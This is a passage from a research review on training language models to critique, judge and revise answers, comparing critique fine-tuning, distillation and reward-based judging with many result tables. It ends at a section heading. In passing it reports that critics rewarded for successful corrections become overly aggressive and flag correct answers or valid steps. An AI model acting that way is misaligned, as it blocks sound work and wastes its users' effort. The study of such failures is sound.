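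Some of the critiques were wrong, even after filtering. The training example that Wang, Nie and colleagues print critiques a solution that gives the wind speed as 12 miles per hour. The exact answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. The critique substitutes 12 into the formula, miscalculates the pressure as 32 pounds instead of 27, and concludes that the solution is completely correct. Of the four problems they tried as training material, this one still produced the best results (the others gave 36.3% to 38.7%), though it is hard to see how such a critique could teach a model to check carefully.

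They also tested critique training on three tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They trained each version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques of one problem from one task, then tested it on all three tasks.

| Accuracy (%) | Causal understanding | Ambiguous pronouns | Time arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| CFT on a causal problem | 41.5 | 25.0 | 9.0 |
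| CFT on a pronoun problem | 34.5 | 24.2 | 2.5 |
| CFT on a time problem | 37.0 | 28.3 | 14.0 |

Averaged over the three tasks, the CFT versions scored 20.4% to 26.4%, and the matching SFT versions scored 10.6% to 13.7%. This shows transfer to other types of task, measured against an SFT control, which the original study lacked. Oddly, training on a pronoun problem didn't raise the pronoun test score any more than training on either of the other tasks. The models must have learned something that all three tasks share. That could be better reasoning, but because the starting score was 5%, it could also be something as basic as ending with an answer the scoring program can read. Wang, Nie and colleagues didn't run the logic tests on the models they had trained on mathematics, so these results don't cover transfer from mathematics to logic.

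### Learning from critiques without writing them

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues argue that a model should learn to use critiques rather than produce them. In their method, critique-guided distillation (CGD), the student first answers a question. A stronger teacher critiques that answer and then writes an improved one. The student trains on the improved answer, with the question, its own first answer and the critique as input:

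loss = −log P(improved answer | question, first answer, critique)

At test time the student sees only the question, as in CFT. It has always practiced writing answers, though, never critiques.

In the main comparison, the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. "Distilled SFT" means training on the teacher's answers without critiques. One CFT version learned from the same Llama teacher, and another used the original 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o.

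| Accuracy (%) | Five mathematics tests | TheoremQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3 | 29.9 | 76.9 |
| Distilled SFT | 43.7 | 31.9 | 77.5 |
| CFT, Llama critiques | 41.5 | 32.2 | not reported |
| CFT, GPT-4o critiques | 43.5 | 35.4 | 55.6 |
| CGD | 46.9 | 36.7 | 76.1 |

(In the middle column, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues print 32.4 and 36.4 for the two CFT versions, but their individual scores average 32.2 and 35.4.)

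On mathematics, CFT with GPT-4o's critiques only matched distilled SFT, and CFT with Llama's critiques did slightly worse. CFT also scored lower than distilled SFT on a second student, S1.1-3B (38.9% vs. 41.7%). But when the training questions came from MetaMathQA, a purely mathematical dataset, CFT scored higher than distilled SFT on mathematics (45.5% vs. 43.4%).

The MetaMathQA run trained on mathematics alone and then tested science, so it also provides the test of transfer that the original study lacked. The GPQA score was 30.8% before CFT and 30.7% after, while ordinary SFT on the dataset's own answers reached 32.8%.

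The MMLU-Pro score did rise in that run, from 31.2% to 38.3%, but the starting score may be too low. Wang, Yue and Chen list the same Llama model at 48.3% on MMLU-Pro, and none of the trained versions in the later study got above 41%. Part of the apparent gain may be correct answers that the scoring had missed before training. The same doubt applies to the 35.4% for CFT with GPT-4o's critiques, which also came from a different teacher than the 31.9% for distilled SFT. With the same teacher, CFT and distilled SFT scored almost the same.

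### Why instruction-following rose in one study and fell in the other

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.3 points on IFEval, whereas CFT improved the score in the original result. The most likely explanation is the difference in starting models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B followed only about a quarter of the instructions before training, so its score had little room to fall, and nearly any training on well-organized text could have helped. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, and practice at writing the same kind of document regardless of the request could easily have undone some of that training. Even after the drop, it followed instructions far better than the Qwen model ever did.

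Kapusuzoglu and colleagues call this format drift and attribute it to training the model to predict critiques. They point to a spike in training loss at the start of CFT, when the model had to switch from answering to critiquing. CGD showed no such spike. But they reported IFEval only for the version with GPT-4o's critiques, while the distilled SFT version learned from a larger model in the student's own family. Some of the damage could therefore come from imitating the writing of a model from a different family.

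The training settings could matter too. Raising the learning rate (the size of each update) from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ cut CFT's average on six reasoning tests from 39.3% to 30.1%, and CGD's from 44.8% to 42.2%. The original study used the higher rate without trouble, but in batches of 512 rather than 64, so it made one eighth as many updates for the same amount of data. CFT therefore seems at least more sensitive to the learning rate than CGD.

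The obvious experiment would be to apply CFT with identical settings to the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model and measure IFEval on both, but neither study did this. Training on critiques of a single problem improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's performance on mathematics, so CFT can help an instruction-tuned model reason, but Wang, Nie and colleagues didn't report how it affected the model's instruction-following.

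### Does the content of the critique matter?

The erroneous critiques in the CFT studies suggest that a critique's content may not matter much. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tested this for CGD by training three groups of models on about 10,000 problems, with the same first answers and improved answers. One group saw the matching critique for each answer, another saw a critique of an unrelated problem, and the third saw the same generic sentence every time.

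| Accuracy (%), mean of three runs | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching critique | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Generic sentence | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| Critique of another problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

Matching critiques gave the best results on all three tests, so their content has some effect. The benefit was modest, at 1.5 points on MATH-500 and one or two questions on each of the competitions. Mismatched critiques gave worse results than a generic sentence, perhaps because the student relied on them and made mistakes as a result.

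This is evidence about models that read critiques during training. None of these studies includes an equivalent test for CFT.

CGD's gains also extended to coding, although its training data contained no code. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, the score rose from 59.7% to 64.6%, or about eight more programs out of 164. CFT with GPT-4o's critiques scored 60.3%.

### Models that already reason at length

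Most of the student models described so far wrote fairly short solutions. Since 2025, many models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and often reconsider their steps. Wang, Nie and colleagues report "mixed results" from using critiques of a single problem to train models that already reasoned well.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a long-reasoning model, on the short WebInstruct critiques. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. The cause may be the shortness of the texts rather than the critiques themselves, because a model that learns to write briefly loses the long working that made it good at these problems. They didn't run a comparison with short ordinary solutions, which would help separate the two explanations.

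Their own method, self-critique fine-tuning, avoids the mismatch. The model solves a math problem and then writes a long critique of its solution. They train on the critique only if it ends with the correct answer. As a control, they train the model on an equal number of its own correct solutions.

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
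| Before training | 55.6 | 39.4 | 91.9 | 47.1 |
| Own solutions | 57.9 | 40.2 | 89.8 | 48.5 |
| Own critiques | 60.2 | 45.4 | 92.4 | 48.7 |

Training on self-written critiques beat training on self-written solutions by two to five points on the mathematics tests. On science the difference was 0.2 points, which is less than one question. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 1.3 points higher on GPQA Diamond after training on its own critiques than after training on its own solutions, while two 1.5-billion-parameter models hardly improved on average. When the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training texts, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.2% on AIME 2024 after training on critiques and 59.2% after training on solutions. Critiques have a much smaller advantage here than in the original CFT study.

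Wang, Song and colleagues also varied the mix of critiques. With 1,000 critiques that corrected wrong solutions and none that confirmed right ones, the four-test average was 60.8%. Adding 500 confirmations gave the best result, 61.7%, and adding more lowered the average to between 60.2% and 60.8%. So a model can get better at solving problems by training only on critiques that find fault. But those critiques give it no practice at recognizing sound solutions, so it may not get better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

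Wang, Song and colleagues tested whether the model changed right answers to wrong ones, but on only 30 problems. Another model had answered the 30 AIME 2024 problems, getting seven right and 23 wrong. Before self-critique training, the 7-billion-parameter model corrected one of the wrong answers and changed two of the right ones to wrong. After training, it corrected four and changed one to wrong. This is the right thing to measure, but a drop from two to one is no evidence that the trained model is less likely to change right answers to wrong ones. The paper also warns that the model may become overly cautious and try to correct valid steps.

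Adding reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o scoring the quality of the model's reflections, raised the GPQA Diamond score to 57.0%, a large gain in a subject outside the mathematical training data. However, the comparison with rewarding only correct answers used a smaller model and tested it only on AIME 2024, so the gain on science could have come from reinforcement learning in general.

*Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also trained long-reasoning models, but let them use their critiques at test time. The training set had just 1,730 examples. Each was either an ordinary solution or a critique of an earlier solution, followed by a new attempt if the earlier one was wrong. At test time the model answered, critiqued the summary of its answer, and tried again until it judged the answer correct or reached a limit. The control was supervised fine-tuning on the same problems without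 critiques.

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.1% on five tests before training, 53.9% with ordinary SFT and 61.9% with Double-Checker. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 64.3%, 71.6% and 75.4%.

Most of the smaller model's gain on AIME 2024 came from the extra rounds of critique. When it answered directly, it scored 57.3%, about the same as ordinary SFT (57.1%). One round of critique raised its score to 62.7%, and three rounds raised it to 66.5%. Three rounds used nearly twice as many tokens as the first answer alone (24,900 against 13,500). The untrained model gained only 1.6 to 2.0 points from reviewing its answer, so training made the rounds more useful, but that is a different benefit from better reasoning in a single attempt. The larger model improved at direct answering, scoring 77.7% against 74.6% for ordinary SFT.

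Xu and colleagues cite GPQA as evidence that Double-Checker generalizes, since the smaller model's score rose from 20.7% to 44.4%. But the starting score is below the 25% expected from guessing on these four-option questions. Wang, Song and colleagues measured the same model without Double-Checker training at 47.1%, which is higher than its score after training. They averaged 16 sampled answers per question, while Xu and colleagues took a single answer with no random sampling. Another model, Light-R1-7B, showed a similar gap, scoring 21.2% in one study and 47.2% in the other. Most of the apparent transfer to science probably comes from fixing a problem with how the model produced answers under Xu and colleagues' settings.

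When Xu and colleagues left out the ordinary solutions in one ablation, the smaller model's average dropped from 61.9% to 52.8%, slightly below ordinary SFT. In the original CFT study, however, adding ordinary solutions lowered the score from 57.1% to 54.8%. Long-reasoning models, like instruction-tuned models, seem to have more existing ability to lose and to need training texts that preserve their normal way of answering. The models trained on their own long critiques didn't need added solutions, perhaps because those critiques already resembled their usual output.

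### Critiques and corrections of the same mistakes

In most of these studies, the critique group and the comparison group trained on texts that differed in several ways at once. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the critique. It studied agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many turns. The agents handled customer service for an airline and a retailer, and shopped in a simulated online store.

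Four student models attempted the tasks. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every action and wrote a critique and a corrected action for each mistake. One version of each student then learned to produce only the critique, and another only the correction. Both versions trained on the same mistakes in the same context, and lightly on the student's own correct actions, which helped preserve its ordinary behavior.

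At test time the agents acted without writing critiques. Training on critiques beat training on corrections in all eight combinations of student and environment, even though the critique-trained models had never trained on the right action for any of their mistakes. The average lead was 5.0 points, or 3.1 without the one combination where the lead was 17.7.

The quality of the critiques depended heavily on the expert's access to reference solutions and grading criteria, which the students did not have. When Zeng and colleagues withheld this information from the expert, the version trained on both critiques and corrections scored 7.5 points lower on average. The critiques may therefore have passed on facts about what the tasks required, as well as a better way of reasoning.

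In customer service, two of the three smaller students did better when they imitated the expert's complete runs than when they trained on critiques and corrections. But when students imitated the expert's runs in the online store, success rates dropped to between 15% and 19%, because they kept searching for products until they ran out of turns. All the tests used new tasks in the environments where the students had trained, so the results show an advantage of critiques over corrections only on familiar kinds of work.

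## Experiments that reward models for judging answers correctly

In critique fine-tuning, a model learns from critiques written by others, so it may pick up mathematics from them as well as practice finding faults. Rewarding verdicts doesn't require these critiques, because the model reasons about a proposed answer in its own words and a program rewards it only if its final verdict is right.

The reasoning before the verdict doesn't affect the reward. The model can therefore find its own way of checking, but it also earns full reward for a correct verdict reached by bad reasoning. That will happen often, because a random verdict is correct half the time when right and wrong answers are equally common, while a guessed answer to a competition problem is almost never correct. A single verdict should therefore teach the model less than a single solution, so it is a little surprising that training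 a model to judge answers improves its problem solving at all.

### Small models that judge their own solutions

To compare the two kinds of training directly, Chen and colleagues trained two copies of each of three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One copy learned to solve problems from DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and the other learned only to judge answers. Both trained for 1,000 steps with the same algorithm, using 128 inputs per step and eight outputs per input.

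Chen and colleagues trained the judging copy on a balanced selection of its own solutions and never rewarded it for solving problems. At each step, they removed malformed and overlong solutions, as well as every problem on which all of the copy's attempts were wrong, and then selected 128 of the remaining solutions.

At test time both copies solved problems in the ordinary way, with 16 attempts at each.

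| Average on six mathematics tests | Accuracy, trained to solve (%) | Accuracy, trained to judge (%) | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The solving and judging copies reached nearly the same accuracy overall. At 7 billion parameters, the solving copy did better on AMC 2023 (65.3% vs. 59.7%) and AIME 2025 (18.1% vs. 11.7%), and the judging copy did better on MATH-500 (74.7% vs. 70.9%) and AIME 2024 (19.4% vs. 16.3%). Each AIME difference amounts to one or two questions. Judging also required more generation per step, since the model had to write about a thousand solutions before writing a thousand verdicts.

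The difference in length is much larger, with the 7-billion-parameter judging copy using about a quarter as many tokens as the solving copy. Chen and colleagues think it had learned when a solution needs checking and so stopped rechecking its work unnecessarily. But they compared two trained copies, and ordinary reinforcement learning may simply have made the solving copy wordy. That could also have lowered its accuracy, because its answers on AIME 2024 averaged 7,053 tokens and some probably hit the 10,240-token limit before finishing.

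This study trained and tested models only on mathematics, so it tests transfer only within that subject. It is interesting because the models were trained to judge answers and then tested on solving problems.

### How much either kind of training added

Matching ordinary training is evidence of improvement only if ordinary training improved the models. Chen and colleagues' main table omits the untrained models' scores, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured two of those models on the same six tests.

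| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.3 | 7.3 | 52.8 | 77.1 | 38.7 | 34.9 | 37.2 |
| Trained to solve | 16.3 | 18.1 | 65.3 | 70.9 | 37.8 | 25.3 | 38.9 |
| Trained to judge | 19.4 | 11.7 | 59.7 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 25.2 | 38.4 |

The reported averages show a gain of one or two points from a thousand steps of either kind of training, which probably understates the improvement. Both trained copies score almost ten points below the untrained model on Minerva, but this seems to be because the two groups scored answers differently, not because training made the model worse. Without Minerva, the averages are 37.6% for the untrained model, 41.7% for the solving copy and 41.1% for the judging copy.

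The gains are mostly in the competitions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the same untrained model scored 73.7% on MATH-500, close to the judging copy's 74.7%, and 12.9% on AIME 2024. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports scores of 9.4% on AIME 2024 and 7.7% on AIME 2025 for the untrained model. The judging copy improved by two or three questions out of 30 on AIME 2024 and hardly at all on MATH-500, by any of these measurements.

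*Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) reports the untrained 3-billion-parameter model's scores on three of the tests: 36.8% on AMC 2023, 5.4% on AIME 2024 and 2.1% on AIME 2025. The copy trained to judge answers scored 46.7%, 9.2% and 6.3%, and the copy trained to solve problems scored 50.9%, 8.1% and 8.1%. Both kinds of training seem to have improved this model.

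With the smallest model, by contrast, training to judge beat training to solve partly because training to solve achieved almost nothing. Hochlehnert and colleagues' scores for the untrained version average 20.9%, above the 20.2% for the copy trained to solve. Chen and colleagues did include the untrained model in one experiment, which took majority votes over many sampled answers. Across four tests, the untrained model averaged 23.1%, compared with 23.4% after training to solve and 25.1% after training to judge.

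Open-Reasoner-Zero, a stronger solving baseline that another group trained by reinforcement learning from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, averages 43.0% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' measurements. The judging result is evidence of transfer from one task to another, but I don't think it shows that training in judging can replace the best training in solving.

### Comparing answers about images

*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, to judge 40,000 pairs of responses to questions about natural images. The model saw the image, the question and both responses, and had to say which response was better or that they were equally good. Nine tenths of the reward depended on matching the preference of human or GPT-based annotators, and one tenth on putting the reasoning and the final answer in the required format.

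Picking the better of two responses is a slightly different skill from judging one answer, because the model can do it without deciding whether either response is right. Wang and colleagues removed the GPT-written explanations from the original dataset so that the model would have to work out its own reasons.

They then tested the model on 26 visual benchmarks and reported an average gain of 5.7%. That figure is relative. The average rose from 54.28 to 57.38, or 3.1 points. It also covers only 24 of the benchmarks, leaving out two tests of operating a computer and including two tests of judging, where an improvement is what the training was for. On the other 22, the individual scores average 53.4 before training and 56.4 after. (The untrained model's individual scores on all 24 actually average 54.0, slightly less than the printed figure.)

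Some of the gain could come from the format. The training taught the model to think before answering, which helps on many questions regardless of what the model has learned about judging. To check this, Wang and colleagues prompted the untrained model to think first, and they trained another copy with a reward for the format alone.

| Average score | Untrained, direct answers | Untrained, told to think first | Format reward only | Judging reward |
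|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image reasoning (9 tests) | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 |
| Video reasoning (2) | 46.3 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| Perception and general questions (7) | 58.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Charts (4) | 73.3 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| All 22 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 |

The format accounts for roughly half of the gain on the reasoning tests but only about a fifth of the gain over all 22 tests, because it has no effect on perception and chart scores or slightly lowers them. Wang and colleagues conclude that judging practice also improved the model's perception. This is plausible because a common way to choose between two descriptions of a picture is to reject the one that mentions something that isn't there.

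The format control is weaker than it looks because training nearly stops once every output follows the format. At that point, all the rewards in a group are equal, so GRPO has no signal to learn from. A better control would keep the same 40,000 pairs and shuffle the preferences. This seems especially worthwhile for a Qwen model, because Qwen's language models have improved on mathematics even with random rewards.

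Results on other models suggest that the Qwen figure is high. The same training raised Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's average on 20 tests by 1.2 points, to 48.4. Two versions of MiMo-VL, a stronger model, gained about one point each, excluding the judging tests. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the format-only control on any of these models.

The judge compares better with ThinkLite-VL-7B, which was trained from the same Qwen model by a different method. ThinkLite-VL-7B was trained on 70,000 ordinary problems, including mathematics and charts, and averages 56.7 on the 22 tests, against 56.4 for the judge. The judge was trained on none of those problems, but its score still rose from 67.8 to 74.0 on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, and from 22.1 to 30.6 on MathVision. The study therefore reaches the second rung, other subjects, and partly reaches the third, since the model improved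 at video questions after training on still images. The gains in operating a computer were small (2.7 to 3.5 on OSWorld and 14.0 to 16.3 on Online-Mind2Web).

Wang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the explanations they had discarded. Four versions of this left the 24-test average between 53.6 and 54.4, about where it started. With this data, the model got better at solving problems from being rewarded for its own judgments but not from imitating someone else's. During the reward training, judging and solving improved together for about the first 200 steps, but solving peaked near step 350 and then began to decline.

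### Does practice at solving improve checking?

Chen and colleagues found that training models to solve problems barely improves their ability to check solutions. Part of the evidence comes from a test in which their models judged solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model whose output none of them had trained on.

| Accuracy of verdicts (%) | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
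|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The asymmetry is large in the smallest model and nearly absent in the largest, where training on solving improved verdicts by 4.4 points and training on judging improved them by 5.0. Three models are too few to establish a trend with size, but they make me doubt that the asymmetry holds generally.

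These are also overall accuracies, with no separate figures for right and wrong solutions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model answers 94% of MATH-500 and 67% of OlympiadBench correctly. Unless Chen and colleagues balanced the test set, a judge that approved everything could have done about as well as the trained ones. Some of the smallest model's 16.7-point improvement may therefore come from approving more solutions rather than from getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

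The asymmetry is stronger in the image models. Before training, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B averaged 61.3 or 62.0 on the two judging tests, depending on the prompt. Four models built from it and trained to solve problems all became worse judges, averaging between 32.3 and 59.8. The model that Wang and colleagues trained to judge reached 68.1. But in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) found that using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to solve problems made it slightly better at checking its own work. Training a model to solve problems does not seem to reliably improve or worsen its checking.

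The asymmetry may arise because a model that checks a solution by solving the problem again also practices solving, and it earns its reward more often when it solves the problem correctly. Ordinary training on solving doesn't require the model to judge answers, so it gives much less practice at judging. If so, part of the apparent transfer from doubting to solving comes from practice at solving.

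One experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that training a model to judge answers does more than give it practice at solving problems. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reasoning on 1,545 problems into partial solutions containing mistakes, which models then had to continue. The copy trained to judge answers reached the right answer clearly more often than either the untrained model or the copy trained to solve problems, which was barely better than the untrained one. If judging practice were only solving practice, the solving copy should have done at least as well as the judging copy. However, the mistakes were artificial, and models tend to notice planted errors more easily than their own.

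### Mixing judging with solving

Training can combine solving and judging. Of the combinations Chen and colleagues tried, alternating phases of the two gave the best averages, at 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for solving alone. For the middle size, judging alone did just as well (29.5%). When every step included both tasks, the largest model averaged 37.2%, less than with solving alone. When it judged for 400 steps and then solved for 600, it averaged 38.7%, about the same as with solving alone.

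Wang and colleagues got their best result from a different order, solving first and judging second. The model already trained to solve problems averaged 56.7 on the 22 tests, and 57.5 after they added judging practice. Judging first and solving second gave 56.5, and simply mixing the two gave 55.5. These differences are small, and both studies picked the best of several schedules, so the best schedule would probably do somewhat worse in a repeat.

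In *Critique-Coder*, simply mixing judging problems with solving problems worked. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which reason at length before answering, on about 23,000 programming problems. The solving-only version wrote a program for every problem, and its reward was the share of test cases the program passed. For the mixed version, the researchers turned a random fifth of the problems into judging problems, in which the model read a finished program and said whether it was correct. Both versions used the same total amount of data and the same settings.

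The student judged programs written by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a larger model that reasons less. That model solved 32% of the problems, whereas the 4-billion-parameter student solved 44% before training, so the student was not copying a better programmer. The labels were rather loose, because a program counted as correct if it passed more than 80% of its test cases. A judge that rejected a program for a bug affecting one test case in ten would have lost its reward.

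| Qwen3-4B, average (%) | Five coding scores | Four logic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.8 | 46.7 |
| Solving only | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| 20% judging | 47.2 | 52.8 |
| 50% judging | 46.2 | not reported |
| 100% judging | 44.5 | not reported |

On coding, the mixture beat solving alone by 1.5 points for the smaller model and 1.7 points for the larger one (51.5% vs. 49.8%). The researchers used LiveCodeBench, one of the five tests, to choose which checkpoint to keep. Without it, the leads are 1.2 and 1.9 points, so the choice of checkpoint doesn't explain the result.

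The logic tasks matter more for the question of transfer because none of them involves code. They come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard and cover time arithmetic, ambiguous pronouns, puzzles about who lives in which house, and deductions from the rules of a board game. Training on the mixture beat training on solving alone on all four, by 3.5 to 4.5 points. This puts the study on the third rung, other types of task, with a baseline that used the same problems and the same training method. JudgeRLVR's result on graduate-level science had a comparable solving baseline but was only on the second rung.

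The logic result comes from only one model. Scores on three of the tasks are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 questions per task, so each lead there is probably only seven to nine questions. The control also doesn't separate the effect of judging from the effect of more varied training. A model that spends a fifth of its training on any second task might generalize better than one that only writes programs. Replacing the judging with, say, mathematics problems would test this.

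The coding model trained only on judging problems scored lower overall than both the solving-only version and the untrained model. Chen and colleagues saw the opposite, and several differences between the setups could explain why. Their models judged their own solutions, in balanced batches, and had modest abilities to begin with, whereas the coding models judged another model's programs and already reasoned well. The coding study's researchers guess that a model trained only on judging drifts toward analyzing programs when it should be writing them. The results only partly fit that guess, since the score on BigCodeBench's subset of hard problems fell from 20.9% to 17.6%, while the LiveCodeBench score rose from 54.2% to 56.6%.

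Mixed training also had the opposite effect on length, with the model reasoning for longer on LiveCodeBench than the solving-only version did. Learning to judge evidently does not always shorten reasoning, and part of the improvement here may come from the extra thinking.

The trained model still couldn't pick out its own best answer. The researchers had it write ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and judge each one 64 times, then kept the program with the most favorable verdicts, but this didn't improve the score. They argue that practice in judging helps the model while it is working toward an answer, not when it evaluates a finished one. That could be true, but they don't report how accurate the model's verdicts were before or after training, so it isn't clear whether training made it a better judge.

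### Training a solver with a verifier's feedback

Wu and Raghunathan trained a separate model to judge solutions. This verifier, a copy of Qwen3-8B, accepts or rejects a solution and explains what is wrong. Finding a mistake is easier with a correct solution at hand, so to train the verifier without human critiques, they showed one copy of the model the reference solution and trained another copy, which couldn't see it, to give the same feedback. They also rewarded the verifier for correct verdicts. When they trained a verifier on that reward alone, its feedback helped a solver revise only marginally more than an untrained verifier's did.

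A solver then trained in a loop with the finished verifier, which stayed fixed. The solver attempted a hard mathematics problem, received the verifier's feedback and tried again. It received a reward if its final answer was correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems had already stopped improving this solver.

Qwen3-8B's first attempts improved, even with no verifier present. On problems it had originally solved less than a fifth of the time, the share of correct first attempts rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. On problems it had never solved in 32 tries, the share rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. The same number of extra steps of ordinary training produced no improvement.

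This result is impressive but only loosely about judging, because training rewarded the solver for right answers and never required it to judge someone else's work. The quality of the feedback also made little difference to first attempts. Averaged over both groups of problems, the solver's first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when it supplied its own feedback without any verifier training. It rose to 29.1% in a version that got no feedback and instead practiced finishing reference solutions from the halfway point.

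About 80% of the improvement appears without a trained verifier, and about 70% without any critique. A likely reason is that all three methods give the solver a second try or a head start, so it sometimes solves very hard problems that it would otherwise always fail and learn nothing from. The trained verifier mattered more when it was available at test time. After 20 rounds of feedback, the solver trained with it reached 43.3%, compared with 39.4% for the solver that used its own feedback.

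The first-attempt gains are on new mathematics problems of the same kind, so they belong on the first rung. Wu and Raghunathan also report large gains in science, where accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 1.5% to 21.0%. But they trained a verifier for science with the same method, and the solver needed that verifier at test time. This result shows that the method works in another subject, but it does not show that a model can carry a skill from mathematics to science.

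Their examples also show that a verdict can be right for the wrong reason. In a problem about a watch that loses two and a half minutes a day, the trained verifier correctly rejected the solver's answer. But the verifier's explanation treated the solver's elapsed time of 140 hours as an error, then calculated the same figure.

### Separate critics and the threshold for objecting

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate critic and keeps the solver's weights frozen. The solver revises its answers after reading the critiques, which raised accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B from 45.7% to 58.4% on MATH and from 80.3% to 89.7% on SVAMP, a set of word problems outside the training data. The SVAMP results show that a critic can help with unfamiliar mathematics problems, but they are not evidence that learning to critique improves a model's own solving, because without the critic the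 solver performs exactly as it did before.

The study is still useful because it is the only one of these that tracked verdicts on right and wrong answers separately during training. Xi and colleagues first tried rewarding the critic based on the results of revision. One version based the reward on whether the revised answer was right, and another on how much revision had improved it. In both, the critic became conservative, mostly leaving answers alone and failing to get many wrong ones fixed. In a third version, the reward was 1.0 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. That critic became aggressive, and it got more wrong answers fixed but also turned more right answers into wrong ones.

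In all three cases, the critic got better at judging either correct or incorrect answers and worse at judging the other kind. This pattern suggests that its threshold for objecting shifted, in a direction that depended on the reward. A developer who mainly rewards successful corrections will therefore probably get a model that objects too much.

Rewarding correct verdicts directly avoided the problem, and the critic got better at judging both right and wrong answers. Xi and colleagues settled on two stages of training. The first rewarded only correct verdicts, and the second added a reward for successful revisions. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time after both stages, compared with 67.6% for a critic that had only imitated written critiques. When the second stage omitted both the verdict reward and the constraint that kept the critic close to its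 first-stage behavior, the 3-billion-parameter critic's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.7%.

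## Experiments that train models to correct their own answers

### The failures of 2023

Early models were bad at correcting their own answers without being told whether they were wrong. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. Accuracy almost always fell.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
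|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama-2 70B, grade-school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2 70B, commonsense questions | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier papers had reported large gains on the same tests, but in those experiments the models stopped revising once their answers matched the answer key, so they revised only wrong answers. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's score on the commonsense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Because revision could never turn a right answer into a wrong one, even random second guesses would raise the score on a multiple-choice test.

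The prompt's wording also affected accuracy. Llama-2's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell to 43.5% with a prompt to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain. So some of the drop came from how readily the model found fault, which the prompt could change. None of the wordings raised accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent gains from self-correction came from extra sampling or better instructions. Several copies of GPT-3.5 debating a problem reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a simple majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. On a constrained writing task, an earlier paper had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67%. With a clearer initial prompt, the score was 81.8% in one attempt, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%.

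Those experiments relied on prompting alone. Researchers have since trained models specifically to revise their answers, and many newer models reconsider their work within a single long response, without a second prompt.

### Why examples of corrections weren't enough

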